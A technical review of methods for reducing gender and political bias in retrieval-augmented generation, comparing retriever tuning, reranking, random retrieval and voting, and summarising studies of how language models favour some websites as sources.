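Kim and colleagues, whose questions asked for one name that could be a man's or a woman's, treated the disparity in a system's answers as a straight-line function of the disparity in what it retrieves:

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the disparity in the answers, E is the disparity in the top-ranked passages, and L is the model's disparity without retrieval. All three run from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). ε covers other influences, such as irrelevant passages. The sensitivity s is 1 if the model follows the passage completely and 0 if the model ignores it. A second test used political questions, with a scale from −1 (liberal views) to 1 (conservative views).

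To find the line, they fine-tuned a small retriever to favour either passages about women or conservative passages, to varying degrees. They connected 20 versions per task to each of six language models, and the points fell close to a straight line in every case. The last column below is not in the paper. It is calculated from the paper's figures, assuming the original retriever also lies on the line.

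| Generator | Task | Model alone | With original retriever | Retriever disparity that balances the answers | Implied sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gender | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gender | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Politics | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Politics | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Politics | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
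| Gemma 2 27B | Politics | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |

A balanced retriever is usually not enough to produce balanced results. By the same line, the 8-billion-parameter Llama would still score about −0.37, or roughly 69 men for every 31 women, if it received men's and women's passages equally often. The retriever has to favour women to offset the generator's bias towards men. A retriever with only 109 million parameters did this even for the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

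The method fails when a model has a strong bias and is little affected by the retrieved passages. On politics, no retriever could balance Qwen 2 7B. The method also ties the retriever to one generator. If a developer tuned the politics retriever for Mistral and then switched to the largest Llama, the line predicts that the previously balanced system would score about 0.49, a strong conservative tilt.

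Kim and colleagues report that tuning the retriever barely hurt search quality, which holds for gender but not for politics. The score for ranking a relevant passage first was 0.526 with the original retriever and at least 0.519 with those tuned for gender, but it fell as low as 0.481 with those tuned for politics.

### Giving each position its own weight

Kim and colleagues retrieved one passage per question. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* extends their line to k passages:

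R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L + ε

Each position in the prompt has its own disparity E and weight w. ReFaRAG, an earlier method from the same team, covered only one passage and only political bias.

Neither method retrains the retriever. Both split the collection by group and, for each position, draw a passage from the first group with a chosen probability m, which makes that position's disparity 2m − 1. Running the system with many different mixtures reveals the weights. Five positions gave 243 mixtures, each tested on 220 gender questions, so one model had to give more than 53,000 answers.

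The weights differed between models, with Llama relying mostly on the first passages for both kinds of bias and Qwen relying more on later ones for gender. For politics, the formula very accurately predicted the results of mixtures left out of the fit. It did much worse for Gemma with five gender passages, explaining only about 40% of the variation.

The new method, FARO, then chooses passages by adjusting their relevance scores. At position p, passage d scores

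relevance(d) − c × w_p × a(d)

where a(d) is 1 for a passage about a woman and −1 for one about a man, and c sets the strength and direction of the correction. Suppose c is −0.08 and the first position has a weight of 0.5. A man's biography with a relevance of 0.86 drops to 0.82, a woman's with 0.80 rises to 0.84, and hers goes first. FARO tries 81 values of c and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted disparity is within 0.1 of zero.

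| Generator | Task | Passages | Disparity before | Disparity after | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gender | 3 | −0.755 | −0.082 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | 3 | −0.623 | −0.041 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gender | 5 | −0.418 | −0.250 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Politics | 5 | −0.250 | 0.040 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Politics | 3 | −0.470 | 0.050 | 0.81 |

Relevance ranges from 0 for the least relevant passages among 20 candidates to 1 for the most relevant. The measured disparity was within the target in 17 of 24 settings. Improving fairness reduced relevance more for gender, because the collection had fewer passages about women, and for politics with Qwen, because the model itself was so strongly biased.

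This trade-off is between fairness and relevance rather than accuracy. One question asks for a philosopher whose work had impact and offers Plato and Susanne Langer as choices. Both are acceptable answers, so the experiment can't show whether less relevant passages lead to more mistakes.

Refusals also distort the scores because they count as zero, which makes disparities look smaller. Before correction, Gemma refused 54% of the gender questions when it had five passages. Its overall score was −0.418, but the disparity among the questions it answered was about −0.9.

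### When disparities cancel out across topics

FARO balances answers over a whole set of questions, so men could dominate the answers about philosophers as long as women dominate the answers to other questions. Park and colleagues found that biases cancelled out in this way in an ordinary RAG system built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Each query names one man and one woman who both qualify, and the system can choose either person, both, neither, or "insufficient information". Over all the test queries, it wrongly chose only the man 9.3% of the time and only the woman 9.2% of the time. By topic, however, it favoured men by 2.1 percentage points on actors and filmmakers, and women by 3.6 points on human rights and 4.1 on Southeast Asia. Because gaps in opposite directions nearly cancel in the overall rates, Park and colleagues average the absolute gaps over nine topics, which gives a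 mean absolute disparity of 0.0169.

Their remedy trains a separate version of the reranker for each topic:

1. Measure which sex the system favours on the topic.
2. Give the generator each of the 30 retrieved passages alone and sample five replies.
3. Pair up passages for the same query. The preferred one leads the generator to name the disfavoured candidate more often.
4. Train the reranker to score the preferred passage higher.

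The main part of the training loss is

loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(other))

where s is the reranker's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. With scores of 1.2 for the preferred passage and 2.0 for the other, the probability is 31%, and training pushes it up. A second term penalises large changes from the original scores, to protect accuracy.

The table compares this correction with others on two question sets. Every training pair came from the first set, RoMQA. Accuracy is the percentage of "both" replies.

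| Method | Disparity, RoMQA | Accuracy, RoMQA | Disparity, TREC | Accuracy, TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0169 | 55.1 | 0.0156 | 89.9 |
| Balance passages by gender | 0.0193 | 55.4 | 0.0112 | 92.1 |
| Counter-biased retriever | 0.0162 | 54.3 | 0.0143 | 89.9 |
| Counter-biased retriever per topic | 0.0118 | 54.8 | 0.0104 | 90.2 |
| Discourage biased wording | 0.0174 | 54.9 | 0.0166 | 89.4 |
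| One reranker for all topics | 0.0175 | 55.5 | 0.0135 | 90.1 |
| One reranker per topic | 0.0083 | 55.2 | 0.0094 | 90.2 |

On RoMQA, balancing the passages by gender made the answers less fair. Park and colleagues suggest that the balancing mostly swapped passages about people other than the two candidates. Even an even mix of passages wouldn't guarantee fair answers. The woman's article reached the top five more often than the man's on eight of the nine topics, yet the system favoured men on four.

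The counter-biased retriever, which follows Kim and colleagues, pushed every topic in the same direction, so it helped on most topics that favoured women and made most of the others worse. Training a retriever for each topic removed much of this problem. The per-topic rerankers improved eight of the nine topics, all except medicine, where only 18% of replies were correct and few passages supported either candidate.

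These disparities were small to begin with. The average fell from 1.7 percentage points to 0.8, whereas the system in Kim and colleagues' test favoured men by 62 points. Park and colleagues also excluded 7 of 16 possible topics because the favoured sex differed between the two halves of the data, which suggests that many topic-level disparities are mostly noise.

Cancellation may also depend on the generator. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average disparity was larger, at 0.0302, but the disparity favoured women on all nine topics, so a single correction across topics could have helped. Per-topic reranking reduced the average to 0.0202.

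### What this implies for a single bias prompt

FairFilter uses the same bias prompt for every topic, and the prompt doesn't specify which gender the bias favors, so it would treat ordinary biographies of men and women alike. The most similar method in the table discourages biased wording by adding a sentence describing gender discrimination to the prompt, then making the words that sentence encourages less likely. Disparity on RoMQA stayed at 0.0170 even when this method's strength was tuned separately for each topic.

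Rewriting the prompt to prefer passages about women would push every topic in the same direction. Park and colleagues trained their rerankers to favour men on every topic, because most topics had favoured women. Disparity rose from 0.0169 to 0.0176, and the tilt towards men on actors and filmmakers more than doubled. A developer who wants to correct disparities with a prompt would probably need to measure each topic first and check the results by topic afterwards.

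### Choosing passages at random, or adding new ones

Kim and colleagues tried a simpler way to vary what the model reads, picking one passage at random from the top three or top eight. This made no noticeable difference because nearly all of the passages were biased in the same direction.

In *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2026) had more success in changing the mix of men and women among the retrieved cases. Their system reads a hospital discharge summary, retrieves similar cases, and picks the patient's main procedure from four options. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right 80% of the time without retrieval and 92% with the five most similar cases. Adding mild randomness to the retrieval brought the mix much closer to that of the whole collection but lowered accuracy by about four points. Strong randomness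 lowered accuracy to about 79%, slightly below the accuracy without retrieval.

It is unclear what patients would gain from this. With ordinary retrieval, the accuracy of answers differed by only about one point between groups, so there was little inequality to correct. The model also received only the names of procedures that similar patients had undergone, not their sex or ethnicity.

*Debias RAG* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds text to counter stereotypes. The system searches a store of biased statements for those closest to the query, then swaps terms in them, such as words for men and women, to create counter-statements. It adds these to the ordinary passages, drops any candidate too similar to the biased statements, and ranks the rest by relevance and by distance from those statements.

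Llama 3 8B preferred the stereotype on 57.7% of StereoSet's gender items without retrieval, 58.9% with plain RAG and 53.9% with DebiasRAG (50% is ideal). But DebiasRAG used StereoSet questions to tune its ranking and may have used some to build its store of biased statements, so this was not an independent test. Chu and colleagues do not report accuracy on factual questions.

One risk of this approach is that it can avoid a stereotype by reversing it. In one of the paper's examples, the original model continued "My mother came into the house" by writing that she started cooking and cleaning. With DebiasRAG, the model wrote that she started drinking beer and playing pool. Counter-stereotyped passages similarly pushed some models' BBQ scores past zero. The similarity check could also delete the history in the invented example about women in computing, because a passage that quotes a stereotype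 to refute it often closely resembles the stereotype.

### Voting across versions of a medical question

Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, combine answers instead of passages. They write 4 to 12 versions of a medical question for patients of different races and genders. The system answers each version, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

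They also test three "filters", none of which removes a passage. One prompts the model to reason step by step, another checks the model's answers for consistency across patient groups, and the third rewords the query to rely less on sensitive terms. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The parity gap is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups.

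| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 18.7% | 0.13 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.5% | 0.10 |
| Consistency across groups | 21.3% | 0.09 |
| Reworded query | 21.0% | 0.11 |
| Majority vote | 22.9% | 0.07 |

When Ji and colleagues removed the vote but kept the filters, accuracy was 21.3% and the gap was 0.09. Voting therefore added 1.6 points of accuracy and narrowed the gap by 0.02. Comparing only with plain RAG overstates the vote's effect because that comparison also includes the effect of the filters.

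A more serious problem is that every score in the table is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Llama 3 8B did even worse, scoring 7.9% to 10.8%. Scores this low suggest that many replies had no answer that could be extracted for scoring, in which case the gap may partly reflect formatting. The remaining gap of 0.07 is also puzzling. If every version of a question received the winning answer, the gap between groups would be zero. Ji and colleagues don't explain why it isn't.

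The result for step-by-step reasoning appears to conflict with Parihar and Cheng's finding that it improved accuracy but increased bias. They measured preferences for stereotyped words, not gaps in accuracy, so both findings could be true.

Even a majority vote that worked perfectly would give the wrong answer to some medical questions. A drug may be safe for most patients but dangerous for one group, and the vote would give that group the majority's answer. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

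### Deletion and rebalancing compared

The methods differ greatly in what they require of a developer:

| Method | Preparation | Extra work per question | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFilter, three passages | None | 3 to 6 more model calls | None |
| Counter-biased retriever | Under 2 GPU-hours per version, 60 versions per task | None | On training passages |
| FARO | Up to 243 test runs over the question set | A short calculation | On every passage |
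| Reranker per topic | 0.44 GPU-hours per training run, repeated for each topic and setting | Identifying the topic | On the people named in training questions |
| Random retrieval | None | Almost none | Only to measure the effect |
| DebiasRAG | A store of biased statements and a list of paired terms | About 2 to 2.4 times the model's original running time | In the list of paired terms |
| Majority vote | None | 3 to 11 more answers | A list of groups to substitute |

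The training time for the per-topic rerankers does not include testing the passages. The generator had to produce five short replies for each of 30 passages per query, or about 22 million replies across nearly 149,000 training queries. That may be reasonable for a large service with a few known topics, but not for a small developer whose users ask about anything.

Labels are another obstacle. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label their training passages. In a check on political documents, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other only 64% of the time. All the gender experiments except Ji and colleagues' also treat gender as binary, so they leave out non-binary people.

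Rebalancing doesn't keep all the evidence either, since a reranker that picks five of 30 passages leaves 25 unread.

The better remedy depends on the harm. Deletion is the obvious choice for a passage with dangerous instructions, because no other passage can usefully offset it. Balance is a poor substitute for deleting a prejudiced passage, because models still guessed more often on ambiguous questions when given a mixture of stereotypes and counter-stereotypes. Reordering is no better than deletion at separating the opinion page's figures from its conclusion. For a disparity that builds up over many harmless passages, rebalancing is the only one of these approaches with good evidence.

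No published experiment seems to compare any of these methods directly with FairFilter. Park and colleagues don't include it among their baselines. A fair comparison would need questions for which the retriever returns both prejudiced passages and an uneven mix of harmless ones.

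## Search tools in use: what they discard and which sources they favour

Commercial search tools already discard much of the text they retrieve to improve accuracy and reduce cost, not to improve fairness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published results for one such filter that show large gains in accuracy but include no measure of fairness. Two 2026 studies of other companies' models suggest that such a measure is needed, because the models favoured some websites over others even when the content was equally good.

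### Filtering with a program

A basic search tool puts everything it finds into the model's prompt, menus and adverts included. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes an alternative that the company released in February 2026:

1. Claude writes a short program that runs the search.
2. The results go to the program and not into the prompt.
3. The program picks out parts of the results, for instance by looking for a word or reading a table.
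4. Claude reads what the program returns, then answers or searches again.

The relevance prompts described earlier have a model read and judge each passage. Here the model writes a rule, and the program applies it to text that the model may never read. This saves tokens, and the program can keep just part of a passage. For the invented question about women in computing, a program that kept only sentences with the word "women" and a percentage could extract the opinion page's figures without its conclusion. But it could also miss the history's account of how firms sold computers as toys for boys, which might contain no percentages. A rule that matches words also can't distinguish between asserting a stereotype and refuting it.

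Anthropic tested two models with and without the filter on two benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. In BrowseComp, the model has to find one fact that is deliberately hard to find online, and it is scored on accuracy. In DeepSearchQA, it has to find every correct answer to a research question. This is scored with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it found.

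| Test | Model | Without filter | With filter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 |
| BrowseComp | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 |
| DeepSearchQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 |

The company reports an average improvement of 11%, which is the mean of these four gains in percentage points, and says the models used 24% fewer input tokens. The gains are larger than the 1 to 6 points that MAIN-RAG's relevance check added, but they may not all come from removing text. The models had no other tools in either condition, so only the filtered version could run code, which also helps with comparing and cross-checking results. A fairer control would let the model run code after reading the full results. The F1 score also can't show whether the filter lost some correct answers while removing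 a larger number of wrong ones.

Using fewer input tokens did not always reduce the cost. Price-weighted token use fell for Sonnet on both tests but rose for Opus, because the model has to write the filtering code and suppliers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, writing 4,800 extra tokens of code cancels out a saving of 24,000 input tokens.

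Filtering is on by default in newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool, according to the current documentation, *Web search tool*. Developers can switch it off. They can also restrict searches to approved websites or block particular ones, which makes their source preferences explicit.

### What providers have measured

Neither the announcement nor the documentation includes a fairness measurement, the amount of text the filter discards, or the sites that text comes from. OpenAI has published several fairness tests of its products, but they measure answers, not which search results a system drops.

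OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. One of its five measures is asymmetric coverage, where an answer stresses one side although several deserve space. A search tool could easily cause this by favouring certain outlets, but OpenAI excluded web search from the test on the grounds that separate systems handle retrieval and source selection.

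OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a product that relies on search, and warns that this reliance may change the model's behaviour. On BBQ, a bias benchmark, the system correctly answered 95% of the questions with a clear answer but only 63% of the ambiguous ones, where it often failed to choose "unknown". When it named someone, it avoided the stereotyped choice 66% of the time. If that figure applies to the ambiguous questions, the BBQ formula gives a bias score of about −12%, meaning that the answers went against stereotypes more often than they followed them.

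The drop in "unknown" answers resembles the effect Hu and colleagues found with retrieved passages. But OpenAI reports the same weakness in o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, so search may not be the cause. Scores for the same model with search switched off would help settle whether search is the cause.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) comes closer to that comparison. In one test, a user gives a name that is more common among men or women and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. OpenAI checked whether the replies differed in stereotyped ways, and the agent did slightly better than earlier models both with and without its tools. Writing a fairy tale rarely requires a web search, though, so the test is weak evidence of how the agent chooses sources.

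### The same text under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a source's name alone affects a model's choice. Twelve models chose between paired texts with nearly the same content but different source labels. For research papers, each pair was two paraphrases of one abstract, and the models were asked which paper better suited a seminar reading list. A source's score is the share of its comparisons in which the models chose it.

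The models' preferences were often strong, but they depended on the subject. In one set of results, papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons on health and 19% on computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons on electronics and 51% on groceries. A sensible person with no other information would choose in roughly the same way. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are desirable.

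In the news experiment, a model chose among three real articles for each of 3,855 events, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. Some of this preference came from the articles themselves, but showing the outlets' names increased the skew, and swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it.

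Asking a model to compare sources by name is a poor way to predict these choices. The standard deviation of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's scores for shopping sites was 16.6 points when it compared the sites directly, but only 1.4 points when it chose between identical products labelled with those sites.

The models were prompted to choose the article that best met journalistic standards or the product that was the better purchase. A source's reputation is reasonable evidence for both choices. A relevance check covers only whether a passage helps answer the query, so these effects may differ in size there.

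### Choices in a live search

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models run real web searches to handle 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results, and the model could select any number of them.

Real results differ in quality as well as source, so the researchers had to separate the two. They had another language model, which could not see the source, judge which of the user's requirements each result met. They then compared results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

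A statistical model turned these comparisons into a rating β for each site, with the average site at zero. The preference score is

τ = (exp(β) − 1) ÷ (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β ÷ 2))

where ν reflects how often the model selects both results or neither. With β at 0.5 and ν at 2, τ is about 0.12, so the model would select that site's results 12 percentage points more often than an average site's. These are the scores for some of the most common sites:

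| Search | Site | Lowest of 12 models | Highest of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Products | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Products | eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Accommodation | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Accommodation | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Accommodation | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Papers | arXiv | +16 | +34 |
| Papers | Medium | −26 | −5 |

The preferences were also strong enough to outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one. The model picked the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and domains) when that result came from a preferred site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. When the sites were reversed, it picked the worse result 2% of the time, and when both sites were neutral, it did so 19% of the time.

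Some of these preferences are probably justified. The academic requirements covered a paper's topic and methods, so a blog post on Medium could meet all of them without being the paper the user wanted. A Facebook page that mentions a hotel may also be less useful than a booking page. The gap between Booking.com and Expedia is harder to justify, since both are hotel booking sites.

Two further experiments isolated the effect of the name. Hiding URLs and site names weakened the preferences, and restoring them widened the gap between preferred and disfavoured sites by 11.7 points on average. Most of the change came from the URL alone. In the second experiment, the models had to choose between two results while the researchers swapped the URLs and kept the text fixed. A result won more often under the preferred site's URL in every model and domain:

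- by 19 to 65 points for products
- by 2.5 to 24 points for accommodation, though three of the twelve differences were not statistically significant
- by 9 to 21 points for papers

In the most extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick chose a product 82% of the time when it had the preferred shop's URL and 18% of the time when it had the other shop's. Forcing a choice between two equally good products probably exaggerates the effect, because the URL only has to break a tie. In the live searches, a model could select both products.

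### What reduced the preference

Models seem to use a result's source to fill in missing information. When a shopper set a price limit and neither result showed a price, one model picked Walmart's product, reasoning that Walmart is usually cheap. Song and colleagues tried three remedies for such cases. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product, where 50% would mean no preference between equally attractive products. The figures after each remedy are calculated from the changes reported in the study.

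| Model | No remedy | Same price added to both | Told that the URL has no bearing on price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

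Telling a model that the source doesn't matter failed here, as it had in the news experiment. Giving it another basis for choosing worked better. Khan and colleagues saw the same contrast with sellers on Amazon, where telling GPT-4.1 nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%. But the instruction in the last column replaces one assumption about a shop with another that may be false, and the developer has to know in advance which shop the model disfavours.

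Retraining was more effective. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products in which the better product carried Amazon's name exactly half the time. Before this training, the models chose Amazon over three rivals in 54% to 63% of equal comparisons; afterwards, they chose it in 50% to 52%. The same method could also create a preference. When the better product carried an invented shop's name in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of equal comparisons.

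For a relevance check, the simplest remedy may be to remove the URL and site name before the model judges the passage, then restore them when it writes the answer, so that the answering model could still weigh a medical journal against an anonymous blog. Neither study tested this on a passage filter, and the swap experiment suggests only that it would remove the part of the preference that depends on the name.

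### How a relevance check can be unfair by itself

In live searches, the sites that models preferred tended to have results that met more requirements on average. This preference resembles what economists call statistical discrimination, or judging an individual by the average of its group. It may improve accuracy overall but still be unfair to a small site with an excellent page, and to the user who never sees that page.

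Favouring some sites over others can also affect the people whom the passages describe. Suppose a relevance check keeps 60% of useful passages from an average site, 75% from preferred sites and 42% from disfavoured ones. These rates are close to the median preferences that Song and colleagues found on the most common sites. Suppose also that preferred sites supply 70% of the useful passages about men but only 40% of those about women, and disfavoured sites supply the rest. The check would then keep about 65 of every 100 useful passages about men and 55 of every 100 about women. As with the harmless biographies of men, a bias check would find no passage to reject.

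The same preference would distort FairFilter's rescue step. At the rates above, the step would fail to restore 25% of the wrongly flagged passages from preferred sites and 58% of those from disfavoured ones. Bias checks already flag harmless text about some minorities too often. If models also disfavour the sites that host community publications and personal accounts, these texts could be wrongly flagged and then be less likely to be restored.

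The split between men and women in this example is invented, and neither study measured how source preferences affect demographic groups. The studies also differ from everyday use. Song and colleagues took their requests from benchmarks, and 572 of the 786 accommodation requests were copies of others with the location changed. All the searches went through one search service, and the models saw only a title, a snippet and a URL. A tool that reads whole pages would have less need to make assumptions about the source.

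Neither study included a Claude model or a model that filters by writing code. Filtering with code might weaken source preferences, because a rule that searches for a number works the same way whoever published it. It might also strengthen them if the model writes a rule to keep only certain sites.

Developers could test how the filter in Anthropic's search tool affects which sites get cited by running their own users' questions with the filter on and off, then comparing how often each retrieved site is cited. The tool always cites its sources and, by default, returns the URL and title of every page it retrieved. But it encrypts the text of the results, so developers would have to fetch the pages again to find out which passages the filter dropped.
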